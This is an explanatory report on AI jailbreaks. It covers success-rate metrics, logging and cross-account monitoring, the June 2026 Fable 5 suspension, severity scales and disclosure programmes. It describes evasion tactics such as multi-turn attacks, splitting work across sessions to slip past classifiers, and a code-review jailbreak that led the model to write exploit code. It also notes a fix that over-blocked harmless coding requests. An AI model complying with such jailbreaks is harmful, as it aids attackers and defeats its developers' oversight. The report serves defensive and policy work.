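A deployer may care more about how much an attack worsens its product's behaviour than about what it takes to find a jailbreak. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, designed the Resilience Gap to measure this. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the share of safe answers under normal conditions minus the share under attack, using the same kinds of hazard and the same grader. If a product gives safe answers to 98% of the original prompts and 88% of the jailbroken ones, the gap is 10 percentage points.

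The gap helps decide whether a product needs more protection against attacks, but ranking products by it can mislead. A second product that falls from 70% to 65% has a gap of only 5 points, although it is much less safe both before and after the attack. A fair comparison therefore also needs the two original rates. The October 2025 version was a draft meant to test the method. MLCommons ran it only on open-weight models and didn't name them, so it can't help anyone choose between suppliers.

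Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 closed models with about 30,000 single prompts and 7,000 multi-turn attacks to see whether an attacker's success with a single prompt predicts success over a longer conversation.

| Model | Success rate with single prompts | Success rate over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
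| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 failed at almost the same rate on single prompts, but GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often as Claude over several turns. In the two Grok rows, turning reasoning on roughly halved the success rate of longer attacks, so a report should state a model's settings.

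The result for Nova 2 Lite is odd because an attacker with several turns can always start with the prompt that would have worked alone, so extra turns shouldn't make attacks fail. The two tests probably used different requests and techniques, which would explain the result and may also explain some of the gap for the other models. Cisco also tested the models without the filters and system prompts that a finished product might have. Conley and Chang's figures are therefore better for deciding which models need testing over several turns than for predicting how often a deployed product will fail.

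None of these rates takes into account how bad each failure is. Cisco's single prompts succeeded most often on hate speech and profanity, and a profane answer counted as much as any other failure. A severity-weighted rate gives each request a weight wᵢ for the harm that a successful answer could do:

weighted rate = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here sᵢ is 1 if the attack on request i succeeds and 0 if it fails. Suppose a test has 90 requests for offensive text, each with a weight of 1, and 10 for weapons help, each with a weight of 20. Against Model A, attacks succeed on 18 of the offensive requests and none of the weapons requests. Against Model B, they succeed on only five requests, all for weapons help. A looks worse by the ordinary rate, at 18% against 5%, but B is much worse by the weighted rate, at 34% against 6%.

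The weights depend on judgement, and a company could choose ones that make its model look better. Publishing a separate rate for each kind of harm avoids this problem and lets readers apply their own weights. FAR.AI similarly tests only severe harms and gives results for each domain.

AISI measures time to jailbreak, which shows how much skilled work a defence can withstand. Davies reported that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The success rate of single prompts is more useful to a deployer worried about casual misuse, while a deployer that expects determined attackers needs to know how long its safeguards last against people who adapt.

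## Logging and monitoring a system in use

Testers can't foresee everything people will do with a released system, so developers also record and examine its real use. An audit log lets investigators reconstruct an incident afterwards. Monitoring uses the same records to find misuse while it is happening, including misuse that got past the classifiers.

### What a log needs to record

A log entry should let someone who wasn't there work out what the user asked, what the system did and why. OpenAI keeps API logs that may include prompts, answers and classifier outputs. An investigator also needs to know which versions and settings were in force, because changing them can change the result of the same request. This invented entry records one exchange with an agent that helps a company manage its computer network.

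| Field | Sample entry | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 18 November 2026, 14:02:31 UTC | The order of events |
| Request | Message 12 of conversation C-2209 | What came before and after |
| Account | Deployer D-118, user U-5C09 | Whose other activity to check |
| Model | Model 4.2, build of 3 November | Which model wrote the answer |
| Safeguards | Exchange classifier 9, cyber threshold 0.70 | Whether a later fix would have changed the result |
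| Settings | System prompt 31, jailbreak filter on, network tools on | What the deployer had chosen |
| Content | Encrypted copy 88142 and its fingerprint; delete on 18 December | What the user and the model wrote |
| Scores | Cyber 0.83, biology 0.01 | Why the classifier acted |
| Action | Stopped the answer after 212 tokens and showed a notice | What the user received |
| Tool calls | Read a list of devices; requested a scan of 40 addresses, which the system blocked | What the agent did outside the conversation |
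| Human decision | 19 November, reviewer R-07: authorised test, false positive | How the case ended |

Without version numbers in the log, an investigator who repeated the request months later couldn't tell whether a different result came from chance or an update. An agent's tool calls can matter more than its text. Here they show that the agent had read the list of devices before the classifier intervened, but never ran the scan.

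The log should cover ordinary exchanges as well as flagged ones. A successful jailbreak may not be flagged, so a log of only flagged exchanges could include an attacker's failed attempts but omit the one that worked.

### Protecting the log

An intruder, or an employee who misuses customer data, has an obvious reason to edit the log. One common protection is a hash chain. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. The system computes each fingerprint from the new record, rᵢ, and the fingerprint before it:

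hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

If someone alters record 500, its fingerprint no longer matches, and the chain breaks at that point. A person who controlled the whole log could recalculate every later fingerprint, so the company should regularly copy the latest one to a system that the log's administrators can't change. The chain exposes tampering but can't show that the system recorded everything. Storing conversations separately, with only their fingerprints in the chain, lets the company delete the text on schedule without breaking the chain.

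The company also has to control who reads the text. At Microsoft, reviewers can open an exchange only if the monitoring system has flagged it or it belongs to a suspicious pattern. They use secured workstations to look up each exchange by its request number, and a manager has to approve their access. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company's reviewers can't alter the log of their own access to customer data.

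Many services delete conversations after about 30 days, but some misuse develops more slowly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes Russia-based freelancers who opened accounts months before they began work on an armed drone swarm. Thirty days of records wouldn't have covered both the account openings and the start of that work. A company can reduce this problem by deleting conversation text early but keeping account details, scores and decisions for longer, subject to any legal duty to keep logs.

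### Patterns across requests and accounts

A classifier that checks one exchange at a time can miss a harmful project made up of harmless-looking parts. Anthropic found a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group hid the software's purpose and split the work across sessions so that no single session revealed the whole aim. The safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests. In another case, a buyer for Russian defence customers asked for supplier lists, quotes and tender documents, each of which looked mundane on its own.

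Repeated attempts also form a pattern. One AI lab sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to extract its hidden reasoning, and then used the few that worked in a larger campaign. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes an automated attack that got past two leading companies' classifiers but raised very many flags, which monitoring across requests could detect.

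Attackers can hide these patterns by using many accounts, so developers try to link accounts that belong to the same people. OpenAI (2025) traced several accounts that were developing malware to what appeared to be one Russian-speaking operator. The largest networks in the published reports belong to companies that copy models by distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A later campaign, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, the traffic moved to another.

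Shared payment details, network addresses and sign-up habits can link accounts like these, but they can also link accounts used only for harmless work. Eight of the nine accounts that Anthropic linked to the drone freelancers had been used only for ordinary jobs.

### The review load

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day and its classifiers flag 0.05% of them, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues reported for their final system. That gives 5,000 flags a day. If one exchange in a million is harmful, there are ten harmful exchanges, so at most ten of the flags are real:

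10 / 5,000 = 0.2%

At five minutes per flag, reading them all would take about 417 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 52 people. They would see about 500 false alarms for every real case, and some would probably start dismissing flags out of habit.

Grouping flags by account shortens the list for reviewers. Suppose a million accounts each send ten exchanges a day, and two of those accounts send all the harmful ones, five each. If the false alarms fall at random, only about 11 harmless accounts will collect two or more in a day. Reviewers who look only at accounts with repeated flags then have about 13 to examine, of which two, or about 15%, are harmful.

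False alarms cluster in certain accounts. A toxicology laboratory might set off dozens a day, so a list of accounts with repeated alarms would be longer than if false alarms were random, and it would include many legitimate professionals. An attacker who sent one harmful request from each of ten accounts wouldn't appear on it unless the company had linked the accounts.

Automated triage can help with both problems because a second model can read each flagged exchange in context. If it forwarded 90% of the real cases and 2% of the false alarms, human reviewers would receive nine real cases and about 100 false ones. The share of real cases would rise to about 8%, but one real case would be missed. By default, Microsoft uses automated review first, then human review where necessary.

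Reviewers still have to decide which cases to read first, and the number of flags is a poor guide. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse. Each account could receive up to 35 points for the actor's intent, skill and evasion, 35 for how much the model could help, and 30 for actual or potential damage. The number of attack techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its score (r = 0.27). A state espionage campaign scored 100 with 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used. It differed from them in using an agent that chained the steps together by itself. The scores reflect Anthropic's own judgement, so the study doesn't show how well either the score or the number of techniques predicts real damage.

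### What monitoring has caught

OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) summarises a later report in which OpenAI described banning accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scams and a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators of an influence campaign who revealed their security precautions by asking ChatGPT to polish their work reports.

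Anthropic's cases range from espionage to fraud. One group, which Anthropic linked to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. A China-based studio used Claude to run over 4,700 invented personas on dating apps that claimed to be fully human. The personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks, and each exchange looked like ordinary role-play. Criminals also stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Monitoring can also protect customers from this kind of misuse, since a thief is likely to use an account differently from its owner.

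These reports cover only the misuse that the companies found, so they can't show what share of all misuse their monitoring catches. Several of the operations had done damage before Anthropic stopped them. The Yemeni group had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and the espionage group had stolen hundreds of gigabytes of data. Guru and colleagues found that the share of banned accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves of their study year, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

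Bans don't necessarily last. In May 2026 Anthropic shut down a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude, but its operator returned within days. The platform's developers then began using more permissive models for the biology requests that Claude would refuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. Each company therefore sees only part of an operation unless the companies share what they find, as Anthropic says it did in several of these cases.

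Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved Fable or Mythos. Timing may partly explain this, since Fable launched only in June 2026, more than halfway through the reporting period. There is also some direct evidence that the safeguards helped. Anthropic saw staff at the Chinese lab Zhipu give up on extracting Fable's cyber abilities and switch to Opus 4.6 and another company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

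### What the main services keep

Retention rules vary by model and by the service that hosts it. The table draws on Anthropic's *Covered Models*, Google's *Additional usage policies*, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, and the data policies of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google's cloud business. AWS is Amazon's cloud division, and Bedrock is its service for renting models. Microsoft's time limit comes from *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Singh, 2025), an employee's answer on the company's forum.

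| Service | What it keeps for abuse monitoring | How long | Who can avoid this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable, from Anthropic | All prompts and answers | At least 30 days | Eligible businesses, temporarily |
| OpenAI's API | Logs that may include prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | Approved customers |
| Gemini API | Prompts, context and answers | 55 days | The policy lists no exceptions |
| Most Gemini models on Google Cloud | Prompts that need investigation after a flag | Up to 90 days | Customers with a master agreement |
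| OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud | Prompts and answers for human review | Up to 30 days | Approved customers |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock | All prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | Eligible customers until 31 December 2026 |
| OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock | Flagged prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | Eligible customers |

As the last two rows show, if a jailbreak raises no flag, AWS still has the conversation for a month when the model is Fable, but has no saved conversation for investigators to review when it is an OpenAI model on Bedrock.

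Customers also need to know which company holds the data. In June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reported that prompts would leave Amazon's systems for human review at Anthropic. AWS now stores and reviews the data itself and doesn't pass it to Anthropic. The documents for Google Cloud seem to conflict. According to Anthropic's help page, the retained data is held in Google's cloud, but according to Google's page, Fable 5 customers must enable sharing with Anthropic. A customer with strict confidentiality duties should settle this in its contract.

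Under a zero-retention contract, the supplier agrees not to keep prompts and answers after processing a request. Real-time classifiers still run, and OpenAI still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. Some OpenAI features, such as stored conversations, don't qualify and keep content until the customer deletes it. OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention for particular models, with written notice, to investigate or prevent severe misuse. It would then keep content that its classifiers flag, and staff could review it.

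Customers can check some of their data retention settings. On Microsoft's platform, the ContentLogging attribute appears with the value "false" only when storage for abuse monitoring is off. On Bedrock, AWS blocks requests to any model that requires retention if the customer has chosen zero retention. OpenAI makes customers with retention exemptions responsible for their own users' compliance, so a deployer with zero retention should keep its own log. Otherwise, it may be impossible to reconstruct an incident in its product.

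### The privacy objection and possible compromises

People tell chatbots things they might otherwise tell only a doctor or a lawyer. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2025), argued that these conversations may be among the most sensitive records a person has. Businesses also have legal concerns. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many customers work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. Anthropic's risk report predicted that data retention would be "unpopular with customers", as quoted in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*.

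Monitoring can expose private information to the company doing it. According to Anthropic's misuse report, the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. In those requests, Anthropic's investigators found surveillance footage, internal company plans and working passwords from people who did not know they were using Claude. Monitoring also brings innocent people under suspicion. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

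The safety case for keeping logs is that some misuse can't be detected from a single exchange. Zero retention can hide such misuse, as the virology platform shows. The platform sent its users' requests through a zero-retention service. Anthropic's classifier still blocked a request about making a virus more transmissible, which started the investigation. But a block doesn't reveal who else is using a platform or what they are working on. Anthropic learned more partly because the platform's developers also used Claude through accounts without zero retention.

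This is a good argument for retaining usage data from the most capable models, where a missed campaign could do the most damage. It is weaker for less capable models, and Anthropic leaves its zero-retention terms for those unchanged.

Both companies now offer business customers a compromise. OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns across related exchanges. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its staff see only the category and severity of an alert. A customer who disagrees with a decision can share the content.

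Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards also lets customers store the data in their own cloud accounts, but it sends flags to the customer's staff for review. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer then has to staff the alert queue. This suits a bank worried about a stolen key or a rogue employee. It would work badly if the customer itself were the attacker, so safety depends heavily on how carefully Anthropic decides who is eligible. OpenAI can act on its alerts directly, but its staff have to judge a case without reading it. Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate, so customers can't yet tell how much these arrangements reduce safety.

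A more private option is to keep only classifier scores. An earlier version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described looking for recurring abuse this way, without storing prompts or answers. The operator can still count an account's suspicious requests, but can't reread them to check whether the classifier was right.

Technical guarantees could make customers less dependent on a company's promises. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, proposes combining encryption with confidential computing, which uses special hardware to shield data from the machine's operator. Remote attestation would let customers verify which program is processing their data. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties. Updates complicate jailbreak defence because a developer that learns of a new attack wants to change its monitoring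 program at once, but customers would then have to verify the new version.

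## Responding to a jailbreak found after release

Monitoring catches some jailbreaks in a released system, and outside researchers, customers and competitors find others. Developers can't expect testing before release to find them all. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes a proof, published in June 2026 by the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The harm a jailbreak does therefore depends partly on how soon the developer learns of it and how the developer responds.

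### From report to fix

A developer needs a reporting channel that outsiders can find and staff who read the reports. A useful report includes the exact prompts and answers, the model, the settings and the time. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic began setting up a team to watch its main channels around the clock.

Staff then try to reproduce the jailbreak on the version the reporter used. Model outputs are partly random, so a few failed attempts don't disprove a report. A jailbreak that works a fifth of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Staff should also send the request without the jailbreak, because if the model answers, the safeguards never covered that request.

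Staff judge severity by comparing the jailbroken answers with what existing tools and weaker models provide, and by trying the same technique on other harmful requests. The result determines how fast the developer has to act. For the worst cases, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

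A proper fix can take weeks, so the developer may need to limit the damage first. Roughly from least to most disruptive for harmless users, it can ban the accounts involved, block the known wording, lower a classifier's threshold, send a whole category of requests to a weaker model or withdraw the model. Staff should also search the logs for other people using the technique.

Retraining a classifier is usually a faster way to make a lasting fix than retraining the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, note that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from only a few examples. The developer then retests the original jailbreak and variations on it. By the rule of three, supporting a claim that the fix blocks over 99% of attempts takes about 300 independent attempts with no successes. The developer should also run the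 old and new safeguards on the same sample of ordinary requests to find out how many more harmless ones the fix blocks.

Finally, the developer tells those affected. The person who reported the jailbreak needs to know whether the fix worked, deployers need to know if their products will behave differently, and other developers' models may have the same weakness. Some laws require reports of serious incidents. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them.

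### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, the most disruptive of these measures came first. Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, on 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported, citing a source close to the company, that Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and that officials hadn't objected.

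On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about its researchers' report on getting past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon may have been responding to a request, since a source told Politico that the government had asked the company for feedback on the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

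At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Nolan, the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

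Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute, and it stopped getting replies at 9:59 pm. The error message suggested using Opus 4.8 instead. A person can switch models, but a product whose code calls only Fable fails, so deployers should set up a fallback model in advance.

In its statement that day, Anthropic said the jailbreak consisted essentially of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Fable found several vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit them. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it had reviewed were minor and already known.

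It later found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable. Those three models could also produce the exploit demonstration, as could GPT-5.4 and four other Claude models: Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders normally ask. Anthropic had supplied the report, but she based her judgment on Amazon's findings rather than Anthropic's description of them.

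### What Sacks and Anthropic say happened

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's account on X the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises it. Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable from Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Amodei declined. Sacks said the government then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. He denied that the controls had any connection with Anthropic's earlier disputes with the government, which included a lawsuit against the Pentagon.

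Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak and a letter without details of the security concern. It argued that recalling models over such findings would essentially stop all new releases by the leading developers if the same standard applied to everyone. A source at the company told Axios that officials had called at 1 pm on Friday and given Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that they did not explain.

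Accounts conflict over how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to pull the model. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that nobody had mentioned a national security threat before the 90-minute demand. Nolan also cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

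Both sides agree that Anthropic kept the model running until the order arrived. Whether that was reasonable depends mostly on which abilities the jailbreak exposed. Sacks argued that a way to operate a cyberweapon is almost certainly serious. If the jailbreak had exposed abilities unique to Mythos, it would have made sense to withdraw the model before finishing the investigation. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models suggests that it exposed no such abilities. Anthropic ran that comparison itself, but others can repeat it, and Moussouris's reading of the report supports the same conclusion.

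The government's complaint about Anthropic's response is harder to dismiss. A source familiar with officials' thinking told Axios that the suspension would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Anthropic couldn't have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes, but it could have paused the model briefly while the two sides compared evidence. The government could also have given Anthropic the report and explained its concern. Anthropic reviewed a report that it believed, but didn't know, was the basis of the order, and that uncertainty makes a jailbreak harder to reproduce.

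### The return on 1 July

On 26 June the government approved returning Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. On 30 June it lifted the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to follow. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. His statement doesn't establish whether the original jailbreak was dangerous.

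The fix was a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the model may still provide some information in a very small fraction of cases, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would block others.

The fix mistakenly blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how many more requests the classifier would flag, so a deployer could measure the increase only by comparing its own block rates before and after the suspension.

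### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Much of the dispute was about how serious the jailbreak was, and the two sides had no agreed way to measure that. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving defenders access to Mythos. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
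|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and techniques |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
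| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain and ease of weaponisation concern different skills. A jailbreak that gives expert-level hacking help but requires great skill with language models to use would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation.

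The total of the four scores corresponds to a level: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0, however broad or easy to use it is. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Anthropic's examples of the highest and lowest levels. A public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets level 4, while one that produces a database attack found in common tutorials gets level 0.

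Reviewers can raise the computed level but can't lower it:

final level = max(computed level, reviewers' level)

Reviewers might raise a jailbreak's level because no fix is likely soon, because it becomes worse when combined with another known weakness, or because one particular output is dangerous enough on its own. The last reason matters because the sum of the scores can understate the danger of a narrow jailbreak. Suppose a jailbreak finds one critical flaw in software that millions of companies use, and the researcher keeps the technique secret. It scores zero for both breadth and discoverability, so its level could be low unless a reviewer raises it.

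A rating should also include a date, because capability gain depends on the tools available at the time. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that finds the vulnerability in December 2021, before any other tool can, gets a more severe rating than one that produces the same output today, which gets level 0 because every scanner now finds the flaw. A rating can also become more severe over time, since publishing a secret technique raises its discoverability.

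By the same reasoning, the Amazon jailbreak would probably get level 0 if Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right. An official who disagreed could check by running the same requests on those models. This is the scale's main attraction, since both sides can test a comparison between models but would find it hard to settle whether a jailbreak is "serious" or "narrow".

### Criticism and rival scales

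The CJS scale borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber calls Anthropic's four criteria a solid foundation but warns against repeating the mistakes organisations made with CVSS. For years, US agencies used its scores to set deadlines for fixing flaws, although the scores don't reflect whether attackers are exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has since replaced that approach.

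The CJS scale has a similar gap because it rates the technique regardless of where someone uses it. A jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot does much less damage than the same jailbreak of an agent that can change a company's live systems. A deployer should therefore treat a published level as a starting point and adjust its response according to the data and tools its product can reach.

Resilient Cyber also objects that the companies whose models are being rated are writing the scale. The rule against lowering a computed level offers limited protection, since a company that wanted a low rating could give low scores on the axes. Resilient Cyber would prefer an industry body such as OWASP to run the scale. OWASP already has a draft system, AIVSS, which covers AI vulnerabilities more broadly. The article's author is a founding member of the AIVSS project, so the preference for OWASP should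 be discounted somewhat, but the developers do have a conflict of interest.

The security company 0DIN has its own scale, the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework, which it uses to score the hundreds of reports its bug bounty receives each month, according to its *JEF Framework Expansion*. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). The proposal could spread a common scale beyond Anthropic's partners, but it would leave developers in charge of the rating system.

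### Where researchers can report jailbreaks

Developers depend on outside reports because even extensive testing misses some jailbreaks. FAR.AI's leaderboard tests found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report one that got the model to help with cyberattacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, and Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models. The table lists the reporting routes they found in August 2026.

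| Developer | Route for jailbreak reports | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) jailbreaks | Only accepted applicants; a confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications |
| Anthropic, CBRN | Bounty | Only accepted applicants; no disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, cyber | Open programme for Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform for security reports | Anyone can submit; no confidentiality agreement and no payment |
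| Google DeepMind | Feedback and legal forms in the product | No guarantee of a reply or action |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | An email address | Jailbreaks are outside its bounty programme |
| Meta | None identified | Jailbreaks are outside its vulnerability programme |

Google argues that jailbreaks don't suit disclosure programmes because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. That may be true of retraining a model, but Anthropic had its new classifier ready within three weeks of the Amazon report. Researchers also can't use Google's forms to describe the method behind a jailbreak, only the particular answers it produced, and Google would need the method to reproduce the jailbreak.

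An email address for safety reports is of little use if nobody responds. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI's safety address evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from acknowledging reports, since a record that they knew of a risk could help someone prove negligence. An understaffed safety team would explain the lack of a human reply equally well.

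### Confidentiality and legal protection

Developers have a good reason to demand secrecy until a jailbreak is fixed, especially if it elicits help with weapons, because publishing the prompt would give attackers the same help the researcher got. That reason is weaker after the fix, yet Anthropic's CBRN terms still forbid participants to discuss resolved jailbreaks without permission.

Such terms may also keep other developers from learning about a jailbreak that works on their models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the agreements leave it unclear whether a participant may warn another company. Traditional software security has a better compromise. Researchers stay silent in public for a few months while the company fixes the flaw, but they can privately warn others affected during that time. Anthropic's cyber programme comes close to this. Researchers can publish once they have agreed the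 timing with the company, and they can report the jailbreak to other developers immediately.

Researchers outside these programmes also face legal risk. Trying to obtain harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, and the safe-harbour promises that protect people who report ordinary security flaws may not apply, because many companies exclude jailbreaks from their security-reporting programmes. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) argue that such barriers lead many researchers to keep quiet or tell only one of the affected companies. They and their colleagues drafted a standard form for reporting flaws and legal wording that developers can adopt to protect good-faith research.

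Without a reporting channel they trust, some researchers will post jailbreaks publicly, and a few may sell them. Anthropic has warned that a lack of well-paid channels could push jailbreaks onto the black market. Its cyber programme is open but unpaid, so it addresses the problem of secrecy better than the lack of a financial incentive to report.

### The proposal for a shared clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose changes in two stages. They want developers to take four steps now:

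- limit confidentiality agreements to prompts and harmful answers, let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and allow reports to governments and other affected developers;
- publish the criteria for a severe jailbreak, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert;
- accept reports all year, across many kinds of harm;
- regularly share jailbreak data and successful fixes with other developers.

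In the medium term, an independent organisation would receive reports, check who sent them and grade them by one standard. It would alert every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo that left reasonable time for a fix. Researchers could then publish and collect a developer-funded bounty. The organisation would publish statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long fixes took. If such a body had existed in June 2026, Anthropic and the government could have received the Amazon report together, with an outside opinion on its severity.

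The model for responding to a jailbreak found after release is CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated fixes for software vulnerabilities since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. The project is at an early stage and works only if developers choose to take part.

A clearing house would also have to protect its collection of working jailbreaks, which would be a valuable target for thieves. Embargoes would suit hosted models better than open-weight ones, because nobody can force people to update their downloaded copies. For open-weight models, the clearing house could still warn developers before they released the next version, but publishing the details of a jailbreak would be dangerous as long as people kept using the old version.

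## What laws and regulators expect

Few of the laws in force in December 2026 mention jailbreaks. Most require protection that is "appropriate", "adequate" or "reasonable", which leaves developers to choose a level of resistance and regulators to decide afterwards whether it was enough. The companies that train the largest models have the heaviest duties, while a hardware shop with an assistant on its website has far fewer.

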